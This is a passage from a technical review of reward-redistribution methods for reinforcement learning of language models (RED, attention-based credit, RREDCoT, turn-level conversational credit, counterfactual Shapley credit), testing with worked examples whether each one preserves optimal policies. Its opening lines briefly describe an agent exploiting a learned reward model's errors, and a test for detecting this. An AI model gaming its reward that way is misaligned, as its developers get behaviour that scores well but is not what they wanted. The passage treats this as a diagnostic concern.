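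The tester should measure the conservation error again on new episodes from the trained policy. In the example with the rare episode, the average error is 20/1,000 = 0.02 on the training data and 20 under the trained policy. If the score on the new rewards rises while the original return stays flat or falls, that is another sign that the agent is exploiting the model's errors.

This last measurement can fail to show that the model assigns too low a total to a good policy's episodes. Suppose the model in the key example assigns the correct total to every episode except those where the agent travels with the key, which get −1 instead of 4. The trained agent never travels, so the conservation error is 0 in all its episodes, although it could earn 4 more by travelling with the key. The test set should therefore also include episodes from other sources, such as human demonstrations, earlier policies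 and an agent trained on the original rewards.

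## Checking the claim in language-model training

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning usually give one score to each finished answer. The score may come from a reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences) or from a program that checks the answer. Answers can be thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) long, so it is hard to tell from the score which parts of the text earned it. Several papers propose methods that spread the score over the text, and cite RUDDER's theorem or potential-based shaping to argue that the optimal policy stays the same.

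In the decision process behind these methods, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. An action appends a token or, in coarser versions, a segment of reasoning or a conversation turn. Appending is deterministic, so when only the model writes, all randomness comes from its own choices.

In language-model training, the state contains the whole history, so every causal redistribution is Markov, and a critic that reads the whole history has the information it needs to bootstrap. We still have to check whether any reward depends on later text, whether the redistributed rewards sum to the original return, and how the update uses each reward.

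### Scoring every prefix with the reward model

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, use the fact that a reward model can score an unfinished answer as well as a finished one. With $R(x, y_{\le t})$ for the score of prompt $x$ and the answer up to token $t$, the reward for a token is the change it causes:

$$r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1}).$$

The changes add up to $R(x,y) - R(x,\emptyset)$, the score of the full answer minus the score of the prompt alone. Suppose the prompt asks whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse, and the reward model scores the prompt at 0.3, the prompt plus "Yes" at 0.7, and the finished answer at 0.8. The word "Yes" then earns 0.4 and the rest earns 0.1, for a total of 0.5 instead of 0.8. If a finished answer that begins with "No" scores −0.4, its total is −0.7. The two answers differ by 1.2 whether we compare their final scores or their total redistributed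 rewards.

Li and colleagues first write that the token rewards add up to the original score, but later acknowledge that the sum differs from it by the prompt's score. They correctly argue that this difference does no harm because it depends only on the prompt, which the model does not choose. The difference arises because the method is potential-based shaping with the prefix score as the potential, and the starting state's potential does not cancel. Adding the prompt's score to the first token's reward would make every total exact. They also describe the rewards as non-Markov because each depends on the previous state, but the current state contains the previous one, so the rewards are Markov.

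The argument holds only when $\gamma = 1$, because the prefix scores do not cancel under a discount. The paper defines the return with a discount factor below 1 but calculates the total without one. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model causes no problem, since it is the same before and after the redistribution.

A reward model learns only from finished answers, so its scores for fragments may be poor. To test how much such errors matter, Li and colleagues added random noise to each token's reward and subtracted the sum of the noise from the last token's reward. Training still worked better than with a single final reward, even when the noise was as large as the normal variation between tokens.

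The experiments covered three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, trained on question answering, among other tasks. With LLaMA-7B and PPO, the average reward-model score rose from 1.455 to 3.475. GPT-4 rated the answers better than the starting model's in 59.5 percent of comparisons, up from 33.5 percent without redistribution. With LLaMA3-8B, wins rose from 38 to 44.5 percent of comparisons, but losses also rose, from 25.5 to 31.5 percent.

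The experiments also used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average reward for other answers to the same prompt. If RLOO uses whole returns, redistribution cannot change its updates, because the prompt's score cancels in the comparison. Any real gain would have to come from a version of RLOO that treats tokens separately.

Redistribution that preserves the optimal policy did not always bring the trained model closer to it. In one set of experiments, the training reward was half the difference between a helpfulness score and a harmfulness score. In two of three comparisons, the reported average of this objective was lower with RED than without it. Adding RED to RLOO lowered the average from 0.24 to 0.11 and the share of safe answers from 44 to 37 percent.

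### Attention weights from a finished answer

Attention-based credit, which Alex Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024, divides the reward model's score among the tokens according to that model's attention weights, which measure how strongly it draws on each part of its input. If the weights over the answer add up to 1, the token rewards add up to the original score. But weights computed on the finished answer can make a token's reward depend on what comes after it.

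Suppose two answers share their first token and differ in the second. The better answer scores 1, and its second token has a weight of 0.1. The worse answer scores 0.5, and its second token has a weight of 0.9.

| Answer | Score | First token's reward | Second token's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Worse | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

A potential over prefixes assigns one number to the prefix that ends with the first token. To reproduce these rewards, that number would have to be 0.9 for one answer and 0.05 for the other, so no such potential exists. The rewards are potential-based shaping only if the running total after each prefix is the same for every continuation. When the totals differ, as they do here, an algorithm that uses whole returns still ranks the answers correctly, but one that uses reward-to-go compares 0.1 with 0.45 and learns to write the worse token.

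Mixing in the original reward can correct the ranking, because the final score is part of every token's reward-to-go. With equal parts original and redistributed reward, the second token's reward-to-go is 0.55 in the better answer and 0.475 in the worse one. The share of original reward needed differs between tasks.

Li and colleagues compared this method with their own. On question answering with LLaMA-7B, PPO reached an average score of −0.428 with attention-based credit and 1.455 without redistribution. They suggest that attention does not reflect what determines the reward model's score. Their experiment does not show whether the lower result comes from this mismatch or from the dependence on later text, and the comparison was run by the developers of a competing method.

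### Weights that sum to one

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. A common algorithm for training them is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of responses to each question. A response's advantage $A$ is its reward minus the group's average reward, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the response, including the chain of thought, gets the same advantage.

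Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *RREDCoT*, want to give more credit to the segments that matter. Sepp Hochreiter, one of the paper's four researchers, also worked on RUDDER. The method splits the chain of thought at markers such as line breaks and merges neighbouring segments in which the model was least uncertain about the next token. After each segment, the program calculates how probable the model finds the reference answer and a reference solution. The increase over the previous segment is the segment's raw weight, an approximation to the change in action value that an optimal redistribution would pay. The program then normalizes the weights and uses them in the update

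$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \sigma_t\, A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\Bigr],$$

where $q$ is the question, $o_t$ is token $t$ of the answer and $\sigma_t$ is its weight. Ielanskyi and colleagues state that the weights must sum to 1 for return-equivalence, and that the optimal policy then stays the same by RUDDER's theorem.

The theorem does not cover this update. It compares expected returns, and the gradient of an expected return multiplies each token's term by the episode's total. Because the weights sum to 1, that total is $A$ regardless of the individual weights. The formula above multiplies each token's term only by that token's own share, so the weights summing to 1 does not guarantee that optimal policies are preserved. An action's own reward is enough if the redistribution is causal and leaves no expected future reward, but a sum of 1 ensures neither condition.

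Equal weights already show the problem. Ielanskyi and colleagues give $1/|o|$, where $|o|$ is the length of the answer, as the standard choice that meets their condition. Suppose a model opens half of its answers with a careful approach and half with a quick one. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.5 and the advantage is 0.5 or −0.5. (Dividing by the standard deviation would only double these numbers.)

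| Opening | Result | Probability | Tokens | Advantage × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Correct | 0.6 | 400 | 0.00125 |
| Careful | Wrong | 0.4 | 100 | −0.005 |
| Quick | Correct | 0.4 | 100 | 0.005 |
| Quick | Wrong | 0.6 | 400 | −0.00125 |

On average, the first token of the careful opening gets 0.6 × 0.00125 − 0.4 × 0.005 = −0.00125, and that of the quick opening gets +0.00125, so the update favours the quick opening, which is right less often. Further training does not correct this. When nearly all answers use the quick opening, the average reward is 0.4, and the first token gets about −0.0007 on average in the careful opening and +0.0018 in the quick one.

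The weights sum to 1 in every answer, but they depend on the answer's length, which is unknown when the model writes the first token. A weight fixed before the model chooses a token would only change the size of the step at that point.

Ielanskyi and colleagues claim that two other GRPO variants, BNPO and DR-GRPO, change the optimal policy because their weights do not sum to 1. By their account, BNPO divides by the number of tokens in the batch and DR-GRPO by a fixed maximum number of tokens. DR-GRPO's fixed divisor multiplies the whole gradient by a constant, which cannot change its direction. In the same example, a divisor of 1,000 gives the careful opening +0.0001 and the quick one −0.0001, which is the right order. BNPO's divisor varies with the sampled answers, but it is the same for every token in a batch and nearly constant if batches are large.

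Their objection does not apply because the update does not treat the shares as rewards and add them up. If it did, with a fixed divisor, an answer of 400 tokens would count four times as much as one of 100.

### Normalizing over the whole trace

Normalization is harmless in one special case even when the weights are unequal. Suppose the chance of a correct answer is 0.5 at the start, rises to 0.8 after a good segment and falls to 0 after a mistake. The right credits are the changes, 0.3 and −0.8. Dividing them by their sum of −0.5 gives weights of −0.6 and 1.6. If the advantage is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, multiplying the weights by it restores 0.3 and −0.8. The sum and the advantage both depend on the outcome, and here they are equal, so the division and multiplication cancel.

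This requires exact values, a group average equal to the initial chance of success, and division by the signed sum. In their main experiment, Ielanskyi and colleagues instead divided by the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values. In the example, the L1 norm is 1.1, so the weights are 0.27 and −0.73 and do not sum to 1. If the advantage is negative for below-average answers, as in GRPO, the credits become −0.14 and +0.36. The update then discourages the good segment and encourages the mistake.

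A smaller experiment used a softmax, which makes all weights positive and makes them sum to 1. It also measured progress towards the model's own answer instead of the reference answer. When the model's answer is wrong, the segments that led to it get most of the blame, which avoids the reversed signs. But a large change late in the trace still reduces the weight of every earlier segment, so the rewards are not causal.

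The estimate of each state's value is too low because it omits the probability of every correct solution outside the reference set. Ielanskyi and colleagues derive this bias and say that it disappears if the references cover every successful solution. With more than one reference, however, their formula averages the probabilities when it should add them, so a complete set of $N$ references would give only $1/N$ of the true value.

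The error in the estimate can vary from segment to segment, so it may not cancel in the differences between them as a constant error would. If the reference solution uses algebra, a segment that begins a promising geometric proof can lower the estimate while the real chance of success rises. The paper acknowledges that the differences could even be "nonsensical" when a problem has several distinct solutions, and assumes that such problems are rare.

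The choice between probabilities and their logarithms also matters. A reference solution of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability below one in a billion, which is negligible next to that of a short answer. Logarithms avoid such tiny numbers but change the credit. A rise from 0.01 to 0.1 gets the same credit as a rise from 0.1 to 1, although the second adds ten times as much to the chance of success.

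The method takes less computation than sampling. In one analysis, generating 20 continuations from each of up to 40 points per answer took about 80 GPU-hours, while computing the RREDCoT weights for the same answers took about 0.3 GPU-hours. Training with redistribution took 1.5 to 2 times as much computation as training without it.

The main experiment trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters for 500 steps on mathematics problems, with answers of up to 25,000 tokens. The model scored higher than one trained with GRPO on four of five tests. It scored 90.8 percent against 85.0 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, but 58.3 against 60.0 on the 2025 AIME. The gains may be real, but they cannot be credited to the redistribution alone, because the two runs also used different learning rates and apparently different reward signals. The paper does not report variation between training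 runs.

### Credit for turns in a conversation

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, redistribute reward over the turns of a conversation and make every total exact. Their agents have to agree on a plan while each knows something the other doesn't. In one scenario, Leo offers to help Maya with a client presentation, but only Maya knows whether she can attend. Leo should review her slides if she can and present in her place if she can't. Each scenario has two versions that differ in one such fact and share no correct plan.

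The agent plays both versions. After each turn, the program asks it, outside the conversation, which plan it would record if the conversation ended there. The potential after turn $t$ is

$$\Phi_t = 0.25\,M_t + 0.10\,d_t.$$

Here $M_t$ is 1 if the plan works in its own version and 0 otherwise. $d_t$ is 1 if this plan works but the plan from the other version would not, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 if both or neither would work. $d_t$ stays at 0 until the deciding fact is known in both conversations. Each turn earns the change in potential, and the last turn also earns the outcome. The potential is 0 at the start and the end, so the last turn's total is the outcome minus the credit already given. With an outcome of 1 and potentials of 0, 0.25, 0.35 and 0, the three turns earn 0.25, 0.10 and 0.65. If the plan fails completely, the last turn earns −0.35 and the three turns sum to 0.

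The tentative plans depend only on what the agent has seen so far, and nothing the agent says later changes the plan from the other version at that turn. A later remark could affect an earlier reward only by changing the judgement of the language model that reads the recorded dialogue to find when the partner disclosed the deciding fact, and the total would still be exact if that happened.

Kang and colleagues use PPO with generalized advantage estimation and $\lambda = 0.95$ per token. A reward 100 tokens away has a direct weight of only about 0.6 percent, so most of the credit passes through the critic. The critic's input includes the conversation but not the results of the plan checks. It can still learn the right values in principle, because it only has to predict their average given the text. However, the policy loss averages over the tokens of each dialogue, which brings back the dependence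 on length from the example with two openings, even when the reward totals are exact.

Training raised the share of successful conversations for Qwen3-8B from 20.4 to 28.3 percent, compared with 25.0 percent for PPO and 26.3 percent for GRPO. On the 240 test tasks, that is a lead of 8 tasks over PPO and 5 over GRPO, with only one training run per method. Moving the same credits to random turns, which should leave the totals unchanged, gave 26.3 percent. This suggests that placement matters, but the difference is also only 5 tasks.

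### Subtracting the return of a baseline policy

The redistributed total can also differ from the return by an amount that varies between episodes. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) propose such a method in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* and test it on small tasks without language. A program reruns a finished episode with some actions replaced by new ones from a baseline policy, and reuses the recorded outcomes wherever the rerun matches the original. The contribution of the replaced actions is the original return minus the new one. An action's Shapley value is the average increase in this contribution when the action joins the replaced set, over all orders in which the actions could join.

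The credits add up to $G - G^{\text{base}}$, where $G$ is the original return and $G^{\text{base}}$ is the return with every action replaced. Suppose an answer has two tokens and earns 1 only if both are right. Both the model and the baseline get each token right half the time. The table gives average credits over the possible reruns.

| Tokens | Return | First credit | Second credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
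| Right, right | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Right, wrong | 0 | 0.125 | −0.375 | −0.25 |
| Wrong, either | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

Every total is 0.25 below the return, because the baseline earns 0.25 on average. In a noisy task, the average difference also depends on chance. If the agent and the baseline pick A, B and C equally often in the three-action example, the baseline return averages 7 when B leads to M and 3.67 when B leads to W, but its average over both outcomes is 6.67, the same as after A or C.

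The invariance proof requires only this last property. The rerun samples new actions, so its average return does not depend on the action the agent took. Subtracting the rerun's return therefore leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, provided the update uses the total. If the baseline policy is fixed, every policy's expected return falls by the same amount. Nearly every episode would have a conservation error, so a tester should check whether the average error differs between actions instead of just logging the errors.

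During training, however, the baseline is the agent's current policy. If the baseline changes along with the agent, every policy has an expected total of 0, so the theorem's claim that both tasks have the same best policies no longer holds. The gradient is still correct if the program treats the baseline as fixed during each update.

The paper also states the gradient result for an update in which each action gets only its own credit, but the proof covers only the total credit. After a correct first token, the return is 1 or 0 depending on the second token. The second token's own credit is 0.375 or −0.375, a difference of only 0.75. The other 0.25 of the difference in return is in the first token's credit, which depends on the second token.

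This error is milder than the one in RREDCoT. If the baseline is the current policy and the state records the whole history, an action's own credit is on average its advantage times a factor between 0 and 1. The factor depends only on earlier actions, so the actions in each state are still ranked correctly. But the factor can become small in a long text, because a rerun that changes an early token never returns to the original text. If each redrawn token had a 90 percent chance of staying the same, the factor for the hundredth token would be about 0.1.

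In a task of 100 steps where only one branch rewards skill, the method outperformed all the alternatives tested, including RUDDER, once the rewards were noisy. Without noise, several alternatives did as well or better. In a second task, the agent had to make up to 25 correct choices in a row while passing up smaller immediate rewards. Only this method kept working beyond ten steps, but it used 16 reruns per episode and did not reduce the total number of simulation steps. For a language model, each rerun would mean generating most of an answer again.
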